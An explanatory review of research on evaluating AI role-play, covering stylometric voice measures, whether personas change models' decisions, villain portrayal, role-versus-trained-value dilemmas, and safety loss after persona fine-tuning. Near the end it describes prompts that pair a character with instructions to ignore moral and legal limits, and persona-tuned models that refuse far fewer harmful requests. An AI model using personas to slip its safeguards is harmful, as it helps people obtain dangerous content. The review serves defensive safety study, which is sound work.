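Suppose a researcher has Sherlock Holmes's lines from a script and two models' imitations of him. These invented figures are frequencies per 1,000 words:

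| Word | Standard deviation | Holmes | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8 | 52 | 46 | 36 |
| I | 10 | 35 | 40 | 55 |
| but | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The average $\mu_i$ cancels out, so each difference is the difference in frequency divided by the standard deviation. For Model 1, the differences are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, and Delta is 0.58. For Model 2, they are 2, 2 and 1.5, and Delta is 1.83. Model 1 is closer to Holmes, and Model 2 could not match it by adding "Elementary" to every reply. A real comparison would use hundreds of words.

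*Character n-grams*, which are short sequences of letters, spaces and punctuation, capture spelling, word endings and accents, like the dropped "g" in the thug's "What's goin' on, John?" A third approach uses *learned author representations*. A neural network learns from texts by many people to place texts by the same person close together, and the distance between two texts then measures how alike they are.

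Subject matter also affects all three. In one study that Wang describes, a classifier using three-character strings fell from 100% to 44.6% accuracy when the authors' subject areas were swapped between training and testing. A learned representation could tell Reddit users apart fairly well, but it did little better than chance when the comparison texts came from the same conversation. Even function words shift with the topic. Holmes will say "I" more often when he is answering questions about his life than when he is questioning a thug.

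Short texts are the other difficulty. In one experiment in Wang's survey, it took about 5,000 words to identify the author of a novel reliably, and at 1,000 words most attributions were wrong. The average RoleBench reply has about 30 words, far too few to judge on its own. But a benchmark can pool replies, and 300 answers from one model playing Holmes would total about 9,000 words. There is often less text from the character to compare them with. *RoleLLM* accepted characters with as few as 25 turns of dialogue, perhaps a few hundred words.

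In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch on the books of each of eight novelists. They then measured how well each model predicted the next token (a word or part of one) in books it hadn't seen. Each author's model predicted that author's books better than the other models did. The same method could test an imitation of Holmes by measuring how well a model trained on Holmes's dialogue predicts it, but each model needed about 643,000 tokens, and few characters say that much.

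### Does stylometry work on characters?

In *Distinguishing Fictional Voices*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) tested learned representations on 28 English novels. They took a character's quotations from one chapter, about 21 on average, and checked whether the models ranked that character's other quotations above those of other characters. They found that most characters had distinct voices. The models that best told characters apart used both style and subject matter, so their success probably depended partly on what the characters talk about. Results varied from novel to novel.

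*From stage to page* (2023) measures how much each character's speech in a play differs from the other characters' speech, and compares this with how much the character's own speech varies. This would be a sensible check before building a benchmark, and a more reliable one than the GPT-4 judgments used in *RoleLLM*.

Neither study scores a machine's imitation of a character. The nearest evidence in Wang's survey concerns imitations of French authors. A classifier that recognised the authors' own texts with 96.6% accuracy recognised only 66.4% of the language models' imitations. It recognised 84% of Mistral's imitations of Proust and 49% of GPT's. A measure that separates imitators this clearly is promising, but its results also have to match the judgments of readers who know Proust.

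Stylometry could be especially useful for detecting a model's own habits. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 people's stories about their own lives. When asked only to improve the stories, all three models shifted all 13 measures of style in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%. The share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

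van Nuenen then tried to match each rewritten story to its original by style. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, where chance would give 0.3%. The stories averaged only 244 words, so matching would have been difficult in any case.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third. It worked much better on emotional vocabulary and long words than on function words and first-person pronouns. Such instructions seem to affect mainly the features that people notice.

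Role-playing differs from editing a story, and a model told to be Jack Sparrow is unlikely to drift towards formal prose. But much of the training data for role-playing is text that a language model has written or reworded, so characters could have different catchphrases and still share the model's sentence rhythms and function words. An LLM judge with similar patterns in its own writing might not detect this similarity between characters.

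### Judges who know the person

Ng, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?*, had language models imitate ordinary people so that the judges could be people who knew them. In their test, called ECHO, ten volunteers filled in a questionnaire about their background, personality and way of speaking. The volunteers and several role-playing systems then answered the same questions. At least seven acquaintances of each volunteer saw pairs of answers and tried to pick the volunteer's own.

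A perfect imitation would fool the acquaintances half the time. OpenAI's custom GPTs came closest, with 48%. RoleGPT fooled them 43% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 42% with GPT-4-Turbo. Ng and colleagues suggest that RoleGPT's answers were too casual or dramatic with the newer model. The difference is small enough to be chance, but their explanation fits RoleGPT's prompt, which was originally used to make GPT-4 play film characters.

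GPT-4 judged the same answers poorly. It chose the machine's answer 91% of the time when asked which one a human had written, and 72% of the time when asked which one a machine had written. It must therefore have picked the machine's answer for both questions in well over half the pairs. GPT-4-Turbo mistook the machine's answer for the human's even more often, while Gemini 1.0 Pro's choices were close to chance.

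Length doesn't explain this. Ng and colleagues compared the judges' choices with a rule that always picks the longer answer and found no clear relation. They suspect that GPT models prefer text from similar models. But every imitation came from a GPT model, so the results can't distinguish that preference from a preference for polished prose.

ECHO's judges are well chosen, but the test covers more than voice, because an acquaintance could spot the real answer from an opinion or a fact. Ng and colleagues first corrected spelling and capitalisation so that judges would concentrate on the content. This prevents easy giveaways but also removes habits that a friend would recognise at once.

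### What a validated measure would need

Fans are the closest equivalent to a fictional character's acquaintances, and script lines that the model hasn't trained on can stand in for the character's real answers. A validation study could show fans a mix of genuine lines and imitations, unlabeled, and report how often the fans agree with one another. The automatic measure should agree with the fans about as often, including on characters that weren't used to design it.

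The replies would all need the same content, or the measure could succeed by detecting the topic instead of the voice. Zhu's method of rewriting one plain sentence in the voices of several characters would keep the content constant. The set should also include the kinds of bad reply that current judges tend to score highly, such as factually correct answers in a polite assistant's voice and caricatures full of catchphrases.

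## Does a model that talks like a character also act like it?

Even a perfect measure of how a character talks would not show what the character decides to do. RoleBench has no score for decisions, and CharacterEval's behaviour score mostly covers gestures. Other researchers have tested in-character behaviour more directly, first by interviewing characters about themselves and later by giving them decisions to make.

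### Interviewing the character

*INCHARACTER* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) measured the personalities of role-playing models with 14 psychological questionnaires. A model, by default GPT-3.5, played 32 characters, half from ChatHaruhi's data and half from RoleLLM's.

Asking the character to rate each statement in the questionnaire from 1 to 5 conflicts with the instruction to stay in character, and the ratings may not match what the character otherwise says. In the paper's illustration, Zhongli from *Genshin Impact* strongly disagrees with the statement that he values artistic experiences, but when an interviewer asks him in ordinary words, he replies that art is everywhere in Liyue.

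Wang and colleagues therefore turned each statement into an open question and asked it in a fresh conversation. A language model then rated the character's traits from the answers. The team withheld the character's name from this model because its ratings might otherwise have reflected fans' descriptions in its training data. They compared the results with votes from a fan website and ratings by people who knew the characters.

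The interviews put a character on the same side of a trait as the human ratings up to 80.7% of the time. The *InCharacter* project page gives an average of 78.9% over all 14 questionnaires. Guessing would be right about half the time, and the calculation leaves out traits on which the human ratings fell near the middle. When characters filled in a standard personality questionnaire themselves, the figure was 63% in one version of the test. GPT-4 was a fairly reliable interviewer, and its ratings correlated at 0.93 with human ratings of the same answers. Character.AI's characters barely reproduced the right personalities, and the team noticed that they tended to say what pleased the user.

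These results are from 2023 and early 2024, and they cover only how characters describe themselves. Holmes's profile in RoleLLM includes his struggles with social interactions, so a model playing him could answer a question about making friends by rephrasing its prompt. That answer wouldn't show whether the model's Holmes would be rude to a dinner guest.

### Stories stopped in the middle

A model playing Holmes may wait politely in a hallway because of his profile, or because it would do so as any character. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish these explanations in *ANIMASK* by removing the character's description at the moment of a decision and running the model again.

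The paper uses 20 English short stories that magazines published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts. It changes the characters' names. A story stayed in the set only if none of the tested models showed signs of having memorised it, so fame should have little effect on the results.

A program stops each story 50 to 70% of the way through. A language model uses the text up to that point to write a persona for each main character. The persona covers traits, values, speech style, relationships, private knowledge, goals and memories. One model then plays all the main characters. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, plays the minor ones and decides the consequences of each action, but nobody directs the plot. The replay ends when the main conflict or every character's goal is settled, when nothing has changed for two rounds, or when it reaches the round limit.

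Six models each played all 40 stories: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. In the original versions, 39 of the 40 stories resolve the main conflict. Of the 240 replays, only seven ended with a goal achieved, while 118 came to a standstill and 102 ran out of rounds. In one story, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts it, and two years later she is engaged to the man who made it. In all six replays she neither accepts nor refuses.

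Part of this difference comes from the set-up, because the replays had no author steering the story towards an ending. The acting prompt also allows caution, hesitation and waiting whenever they suit the character, and forbids adding drama "for its own sake". The endings are therefore weaker evidence about the models than the individual decisions, where the same prompt applies with and without the persona.

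### One decision in Lady Varne's house

Zhang and colleagues place each decision on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes.

| Step | What the character does |
|---|---|
| Yield | Gives way, backs down or complies under pressure |
| Hold | Waits, watches or puts off acting |
| Press | Pursues a goal by ordinary means, such as asking, proposing or cooperating |
| Oppose | Openly refuses, accuses, challenges or makes demands |
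| Cross | Uses force, threats, coercion, theft or deception, or breaks a rule |

In one of the English stories, the restorers Caspar Wick and Nell Sorrel have finished a job in Lady Isolde Varne's manor and want to be paid and leave. In GPT-5.5's replay, Isolde has the front door kept shut and orders Caspar into the foyer and Nell into the morning room. Caspar moves closer to Nell, says, "No, I think not," and insists that they will stay together.

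An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first reads Caspar's persona and the situation, but not what he did, and names the step the persona calls for. Caspar values protecting a trusted companion above his own comfort, so the judge names "oppose". It may add a neighbouring step if the persona clearly supports one, but here it adds none.

The judge then labels what Caspar did. It first checks whether he used force, threats or deception, and he did not. It then checks whether he openly opposed someone. He did, so the label is "oppose".

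For the comparison, the researchers replace the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story." Caspar keeps his name, location, factual memories and the story so far. Without the persona, Caspar walks towards the foyer as Isolde ordered, looking for exits on the way, and the judge labels his action "press".

Two rates summarise many such decisions:

$$\text{adherence} = \Pr[\,y \in I\,], \qquad \text{efficacy} = \Pr[\,y \in I \ \text{and}\ y^0 \neq y\,]$$

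Here $I$ is the set of steps that the persona supports, $y$ is the step the character took, and $y^0$ is the step the model took without the persona, which the paper calls the default. *Adherence* is the share of decisions in which the character's step fits the persona. *Efficacy* is the share in which the step fits and the persona also changed it. Caspar's refusal counts towards both. If the model had also refused without the persona, the refusal would count only towards adherence.

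The label for the default is debatable, because the checklist puts complying under pressure ahead of pursuing a goal, and walking to the foyer on Isolde's orders looks a lot like "yield". Efficacy is the same under either label, since neither is "oppose", but such labeling choices affect how cautious the model appears.

### How often the persona changed the decision

At five points in each replay, the researchers also interviewed the characters outside the story about their knowledge, relationships and traits. Each model's average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100. But the baseline was also high. GPT-5.5 scored about 79 with no persona, because it could infer a lot about the characters from the story.

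The judge labelled 3,846 decisions. The rates below come from the 2,824 made by characters whose interviews were good enough to show that the persona was still present.

| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Default already fits the persona | Persona prevails when the default does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 74% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 73% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.83 | 0.07 | 81% | 36% |
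| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.86 | 0.18 | 74% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 72% | 54% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.84 | 0.16 | 74% | 60% |

The adherence column shows that the models act in character more than 80% of the time, but in about three quarters of decisions the model would have acted suitably without knowing whom it was playing. More than half of the actions the personas called for were "press", and assistants routinely ask, propose and cooperate without a persona. The persona demonstrably changed the step in fewer than one decision in five.

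A character's trait score in interviews did not predict how much it affected the model's decisions (its efficacy). The correlation between the two ranged from −0.22 to 0.09, depending on the model. In Claude's replay, Isolde says in every interview that her supremacy comes before any moral restraint, and her trait score of 100 each time makes her one of the most faithful characters in the study by that measure. But when her persona calls for a forceful act, she backs away, exactly as Claude does without the persona.

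Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is the cautious party. Without a persona, it took a weaker step than the persona called for in about one decision in six, and a stronger one in about one in ten. With the persona in place, the picture is more mixed:

| Step the persona calls for | Character takes that step | Character takes a weaker step | Model without persona takes the step called for | Share of decisions |
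|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 67% | 0% | 59% | 4.5% |
| Hold | 69% | 3% | 66% | 6.8% |
| Press | 86% | 3% | 80% | 52.9% |
| Oppose | 85% | 8% | 70% | 18.3% |
| Cross | 80% | 20% | 66% | 17.5% |

Characters who should have given way failed to do so a third of the time, more often than characters who should have crossed a line failed to cross it. Weighted by each row's share, roughly 7% of all actions were weaker than the persona called for and roughly 10% were stronger. The finished performances therefore drift from both ends of the scale towards the middle. They are not timid in general, and are cautious mainly when a character should lie, steal or threaten someone.

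Efficacy probably understates how much a persona affects a model's decisions. When the researchers remove Caspar's persona in round 13, the model's input still includes twelve rounds in which he acted in character. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat efficacy as a lower limit on the share of decisions the persona changed, and adherence as the upper limit. For GPT-5.5, that share could be anywhere from 17% to 86%.

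Chance, by contrast, raises the efficacy, because a model can take a different step when it faces the same decision twice. Repeating each decision with the persona still in place would show how much of the efficacy is due to chance.

The five steps also don't account for wording. As he refuses, Caspar thinks that separation "is how houses swallow people", a line with a lot of character. He would get the same label if he had thought nothing of the kind and just said "I refuse". This helps separate acts from talk, but it also means that a persona could change every sentence of a scene and still have an efficacy of zero.

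### Would people label the decisions the same way?

One LLM judge assigned all these labels, and its developer also made one of the six actors. To check the judge, three of the paper's authors independently labelled 300 decisions without seeing its answers. The table gives the chance-corrected agreement (kappa).

| Label | Agreement among the three people | Judge's agreement with their majority |
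|---|---|---|
| Step the persona calls for | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Step the character took | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Step taken without the persona | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Zhang and colleagues count the judge as reliable if it agrees with the majority of the human labellers at least as well as the labellers agree with each other. This standard is a little lenient, since the majority view of three people is steadier than any one person's view. The low agreement among the labellers is a bigger problem. If three of the researchers behind the scale often disagree about what a persona calls for, adherence can't be measured precisely, whoever does the labelling.

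The main finding, however, holds when human labels replace the judge's. Adherence was 0.73 by the human labels and 0.69 by the judge's. Efficacy was 0.18 by the human labels and 0.25 by the judge's, so by the human labels the personas changed even fewer decisions. (Both efficacy figures are higher than most of the rates above because the sample deliberately included more cases in which the default didn't fit.) Gemini's unusually low efficacy is less certain, because the judge agreed least with people about Gemini's defaults, with a kappa of 0.47 on about 25 decisions.

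### Villains who shout instead of scheming

If models hold back mainly from lying, stealing and threatening, they should play villains worst. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 characters from CoSER's novels, 200 at each of four moral levels assigned by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models, all available in 2025, received a character profile and a scene to continue.

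An LLM judge listed the inconsistencies with the character's traits and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the largest one and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. A villain with a single flaw of severity 4 who speaks six times gets $5 - 2 - 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5$.

| Moral level | Example | Average score |
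|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | – | 3.14 |
| Egoists | – | 2.71 |
| Villains | Joffrey Baratheon in *A Song of Ice and Fire* | 2.62 |

Scores fall most between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty seems to start with selfishness, well before outright evil. The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59 points, about what four extra turns of dialogue are worth under the formula, so a difference in how much villains and heroes speak could shrink or widen it.

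The examples suggest that a model can go wrong by replacing a villain's deception with open aggression. In one scene, Maeve, a queen who lives by charm and deception, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a battle of wits with "calculated smiles and subtle provocations". Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back in pieces.

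Claude's Maeve is not too nice, but she is a different villain from the original because the model replaced a lie with an insult. This made her more openly hostile but moved her one step down the *ANIMASK* scale, from "cross" (deception) to "oppose" (open insults). Both studies would be consistent with models writing anger more easily than deceit.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. They point out that among the villains' negative traits, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) drew the highest penalties. They also note that Claude models dropped sharply when playing villains, despite ranking near the top as general chatbots.

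The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Villains whom the profiles describe as loyal had an average penalty of 3.74, higher than for any of those traits, even though no safety training discourages loyalty. The two lowest scores for villains came from Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, not Claude. Nobody measured how much safety training each model had received. Scheming may just be hard to write, because the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants to hide. But letting the models reason first didn't help. Across seven models, the average score for villains was 2.59 without a reasoning mode and 2.57 with one. Comparing one model before and after safety training would test the explanation better than ranking different models.

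### When the role's values conflict with the model's training

Playing a villain can involve many skills at once, but *RoleCDE* tests only a single choice between an option that fits a role's values and one that fits the values developers train into models. GPT-4o wrote the 23,871 dilemmas, one at each of three difficulty levels for each of almost 8,000 roles. The roles are general types, such as a trade compliance officer, rather than particular characters.

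The model picks an option and explains why. An LLM judge then sorts the reply into one of four groups by which option the model chose and whether it seriously weighed the other. The main result is the share of dilemmas in which the model chose the role's option, whether or not it seriously weighed the other.

Of the 17 models, 12 followed the role less than half the time. The rate ranged from 12.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 58.5% for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.1 at about 25%. Harder dilemmas made little difference. The type of role mattered more, as models followed the role more often when playing relatives and carers than when playing officials and technical experts.

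*RoleCDE* calls this "Role-Value Decoupling" and treats it as a fault to correct. But the printed example raises doubts about what the models were failing to do. The role is a community leader who connects people in her neighbourhood and reports local problems. An influential resident will withdraw support from community projects unless she puts the resident's personal demands first. Yet the value assigned to her role is to champion "personal gain over communal considerations".

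That is an odd value for a community leader. GPT-4o had to write role values that directly oppose the conventional ones, and here it wrote one that also conflicts with the role. A model that chooses the community, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did, goes against its instructions but plays a more believable community leader. At least some of the low scores may therefore come from answers that fit the role better than the answer key does.

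The check on GPT-4o as a judge is also limited, because the reported comparison covers only totals. On 1,000 dilemmas, three volunteers put nearly the same share of replies into each of the four groups as GPT-4o did, but they could still have disagreed with it about many individual replies.

Training on more of these dilemmas raised the share of role-consistent choices in all eight role categories. The trained Qwen model sided with the resident and explained that her role was to champion personal gain. In the training data, the conventional choice is always option A and the role's choice is always option B, so the model may partly have learned to answer "B". Shuffling the options would show how much it relies on their position.

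This training left the models' RoleBench scores almost unchanged, so a model's choices can change without noticeably changing its score.

### Harry Potter at eleven and at fifteen

A model can also get a character wrong by acting like an earlier or later version of them. *ArcANE* used language models to trace how characters change over a novel and to divide each change into phases. One of Harry Potter's changes runs from "Punitive Justice" in the first book to "Empathic Forgiveness" in the fifth.

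The test uses the same question at each phase of the story. A former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks Harry for help. Harry is expected to refuse early in the story, hesitate in the middle and agree later on. A model that plays him the same way throughout will give the wrong answer in at least one phase, even if every reply sounds like him.

The full dataset has 570 of these character arcs and 4,854 test scenarios from 19 novels. The main results cover 25 characters from five novels, after human annotators approved 205 of 223 proposed arcs. An LLM judge scores the character's action and reasoning from 1 to 100 against the expected answer for that phase. It also scores whether the replies change in the right direction across the story.

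These are the overall scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the general models in the test, with different information in its prompt:

| Information about the story so far | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the character's name and the chapter | 52.4 |
| Summaries of the last five chapters | 57.2 |
| Passages retrieved from the novel | 56.7 |
| The character's arc up to that chapter | 62.4 |

All six models did best with the arc, by 2.2 to 8.4 points over the best alternative. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the arc's lead was only 0.5 points on scenes from the novel itself, where a retrieved passage can supply the answer. The lead was 7.7 points on situations outside the story's world, which are closer to what users ask of a chatbot.

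This result is slightly circular, because the same process wrote the arcs and the expected answers. If the prompt says that Harry has reached "Empathic Forgiveness", the model already has much of what it needs to answer the bully. Two of the three models did about as well with only the names of the change and the current phase as with the full arc, which was about 40 times longer. This is useful for developers, who can easily add a short note about where the character stands, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the models understand how the character developed.

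Training also helped. With the arc in its prompt, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 50.1 to 60.4 after fine-tuning and DPO, the preference method described earlier. In each DPO pair, the rejected reply came from a different phase of the same character's story. In one pair for Don Quixote, both replies keep his chivalrous manner, so a judge of speaking style would have little reason to prefer either. Only the chosen reply has him soften the knightly pose and turn to his family, as he does when he repents.

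*ArcANE* is also evidence that safety training doesn't explain every failure to act in character. A model that has the young Harry forgive his bully may be too kind, but excessive kindness can't explain why a model would have the older Harry refuse. Some failures occur because the model gets wrong what the character is like at that point in the story, and making it less cautious would not fix them.

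### A failure of fidelity, or a limit worth having?

People disagree about whether it is a fault when a model's caution stops it from acting like its character. Yi and colleagues think it is, because fiction needs convincing liars and a model that can't deceive anyone plays Maeve poorly. They also worry about education and social science. If researchers simulate a society with characters who all avoid conflict, they may mistake the model's tendencies for human behaviour.

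One reason to limit a persona's control over a model's actions is that almost anyone can write a persona. Without a limit, a user could get any behaviour by describing a character who would do it. In *RoleCDE*, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. Hiding the problem may make a good plot in a novel, but a company that gives a model this job presumably wants the problem reported, whatever the persona says about profit. CharacterBench partly reflects this view, with a score that rewards models for staying moral when the character's profile is immoral.

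When Maeve lies to Erawan, nobody is deceived, because both are fictional. But when she talks to a user, the model has to manipulate a real person to stay in character. Some users knowingly choose this, while others may forget that she is fictional.

The caution that these studies found serves neither safety nor faithful role-play very well. It is too weak to be a safeguard, since characters in *ANIMASK* crossed the line in 80% of the cases where their personas called for it, and fine-tuning on *RoleCDE*'s dilemmas shifted models' choices fairly easily. It is also too broad, because it keeps characters from making choices that would put nobody at risk, such as the secretary accepting the offer to save her cousin.

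A developer would probably instead want characters to be free to do terrible things to each other in a story, but the model to keep its own standards when an action has effects outside the story. None of these tests can show whether a model makes that distinction, because all the decisions in them are fictional or hypothetical. A better test would give a model the same ruthless persona twice, once in a story and once with access to working tools, and compare what it does.

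## What does playing a character cost in accuracy and safety?

A model playing a character may give a worse answer because the character wouldn't know a better one, or help with a harmful request because the character has no scruples. These effects differ depending on whether the character comes from the prompt or from fine-tuning.

### Stifler and the boiling point of water

RoleBench includes three replies from Stifler about the boiling point of water. The one in which he swears and gives no answer may be the most faithful to the character, because he might not know the temperature and certainly wouldn't care, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the temperature.

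Wang and colleagues give these replies as an example that passed all three of their quality checks, including the one for "correctly and elegantly" embodying the character. A reply from Colonel Jessep, the Marine commander in *A Few Good Men*, failed that check. He was told to search the web for articles on "the topic provided", though the instruction contains no topic, and he answers that he leads Marines and doesn't do internet searches. Both characters refuse, in their own voices, a task they consider beneath them. Jessep also says "You can't handle the truth!", which may have counted against him, but it is hard to find a rule by which one reply clearly passes and the other fails.

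In the other two replies, Stifler grumbles but answers correctly, which suits both the character and the user. This works only if the character could plausibly know the answer, and Beethoven couldn't plausibly answer a question about Python.

RAW, the RoleBench score meant to measure accuracy, can't show how much accuracy a model loses by playing a character. In *Beware of Your Po!*, adding a character prompt to Llama-3-8B raised RAW from 20.5 to 22.5, and fine-tuning raised it to 27.7. These gains are more likely due to shorter replies than to greater accuracy, because the prompt and the training data both encourage short replies, which score higher on RAW.

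### Giving the model a job

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure of what a prompted role does. The researchers started with real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except for the role, and added the same constraints to both. These included a word count, a forbidden keyword and a fixed closing phrase, all of which a program can check. Another model then played the user for three to five turns, and an LLM judge scored the replies against a checklist.

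The table shows how many percentage points each score changed when the model had a role. A negative number means the role made the model worse.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete procedure | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.6 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.1 | −27.1 |
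| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

Playing a character most clearly harms instruction following, which got much worse for all eight models. The drop stayed the same after a correction for length, so longer replies don't explain it. Compliance fell more for constraints on the body of the text than for constraints on its outer format. In one example, the model has to write a hospital guideline on heart failure that contains no commas and starts with a title in a set format. Without a role, it follows the format and gives generic advice. As a cardiologist, it gives more expert advice but breaks the format and cites a reference that the paper marks as fabricated.

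A drop of 17 to 30 points is surprisingly large for a few added words. Some of it may come from later turns, where the simulated user responds to different replies and the two conversations diverge.

Ji and colleagues count an increase in "unsupported specifics" as a second drawback of roles. These are statistics, citations, names and similar details that a reply asserts without any basis in the conversation. But the changes are small, two models improved slightly, and the effect disappears after the correction for length. The judge also didn't look anything up, so an unsupported statistic may still be true.

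The gains in expert depth and procedure are better supported. They held up on average with judges from three other companies, and the main judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. It is unclear whether the replies were more correct, because the direction of that result depended on the judge.

These roles are jobs, so the gains probably don't carry over to most fictional characters. Playing Stifler convincingly, for example, means hiding expertise that a model would show when playing a cardiologist. The model could easily be just as bad at following instructions when playing Stifler, since the character would ignore a request for a set number of sentences.

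### Thinking before answering in character

Step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it replies, helps with mathematics and programming. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* covers 24 models and compares 17 of them with and without such reasoning on six benchmarks. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four: CharacterEval, SocialBench, a set of Harry Potter dialogues, and CroSS-MR, a multiple-choice test about characters' motives. It tended to raise scores on RoleBench and on InCharacter's personality interviews. Models trained to reason, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also generally did poorly.

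To find out why, the researchers examined cases in which Qwen2.5-7B did worse with reasoning, and they give two causes. One is "attention diversion", in which the model has to reason and play its role at the same time. The other is "linguistic style drift", in which the orderly, formal tone of the reasoning carries over into the reply.

Style drift can't be the whole explanation, because CroSS-MR and much of SocialBench are multiple choice, where the model's tone doesn't affect the score. The paper's example isn't very convincing either. GPT-4-Turbo, playing Jack Sparrow, is told that someone has stolen his boat. Without reasoning first, it replies that the boat is "temporarily misplaced". After reasoning, it says it will "just steal her back". The paper presents the first reply as better, but the second is hardly formal, and stealing back his own ship is just what Sparrow would do.

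The reasoning in that study was generic. In 2026, *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* had models reason from the character's point of view. The model works out what the other person wants, how the character feels and how much of that to show, and then what the character would do, even if it is unwise. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's score by 5.2% on CoSER's test and 4.2% on CharacterBench. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B also improved on CoSER's test, but its CharacterBench score fell from 3.77 to 3.68.

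The same team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to reason this way, and its CoSER average rose from 41.3 to 47.7. The scenes became more coherent and more human, but the score for character fidelity, one of the four parts of that average, rose only from 37.4 to 37.5.

Tang and colleagues found that reasoning had a clearer benefit for factual accuracy. On CharacterBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.36 out of 5 on facts about the character before any role-play training, 2.17 after plain fine-tuning, and 2.69 after reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning about the role. Reasoning therefore doesn't always harm role-playing, but how much it helps depends on the model, the kind of reasoning and what the benchmark measures.

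### Fewer refusals after fine-tuning

The loss of safety from fine-tuning is larger and better documented. *Beware of Your Po!* trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of RoleBench's 95 English characters and gave every copy 520 harmful requests. The original model refused 98.5% of the requests, while the trained copies refused 74.8% on average.

The copy trained on the film killer Freddy Krueger refused only 23.5% of harmful requests and Gaston's refused 44.7%, while Stephen Hawking's refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine's 94.0%. The paper concludes that models playing more villainous characters lose more safety. These examples fit, but the comparison covers only ten characters, and the researchers themselves sorted them into good, bad and mixed. Models playing friendly characters can also give harmful answers. The model playing Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda* named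 in the paper's title, used his jokey manner to justify one.

RoleBench is a likely cause of the general decline. Wang and colleagues filtered out refusals, so a model fine-tuned on the data is trained on hundreds of requests with almost no examples of a character refusing one. The filtering applies to Hawking as much as to Krueger, so it can't explain the gap between them. Training another copy of the model on the same questions with plain answers would show how much of the decline comes from fine-tuning in general and how much from the character.

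GPT-4o checked only whether each reply explicitly rejected the request, and a reply that doesn't can still be harmless. In one printed example, the trained Gaston boasts about himself when asked about a poisonous substance. His reply gives a poisoner no useful help, but it also leaves out the warning that the original model gave.

In the study, a malicious prompt that combined a character with explicit instructions to ignore moral and legal limits cut the refusal rate on a different set of requests from 91.4% to 63.3%. The study doesn't report refusal rates for prompts that only assign a character, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of asking a model to play Gaston. A developer can also delete a prompt, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

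### Can training keep both the voice and the refusals?

The remedy in *Beware of Your Po!* is a training method called SaRFT. It first looks for risky examples in a character's training data. For each question $x$ and stored reply $y$, it compares two prompted versions of the original model. One has the character's profile, and the other has the profile plus the instructions to ignore moral and legal limits. SaRFT flags the example if

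$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} > \log\frac{\pi_{\text{role}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model with no prompt. Since $\pi_0$ is on both sides, it cancels, and the rule just asks which prompt makes the reply more probable. The method flagged 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's.

Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

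The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss. The second grows as the model's probabilities on the flagged examples move away from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. These are the averages for ten characters when training changes all the weights. The refusal figure is the average over three sets of harmful requests, and the RoleBench figure is the average of RAW and SPE.

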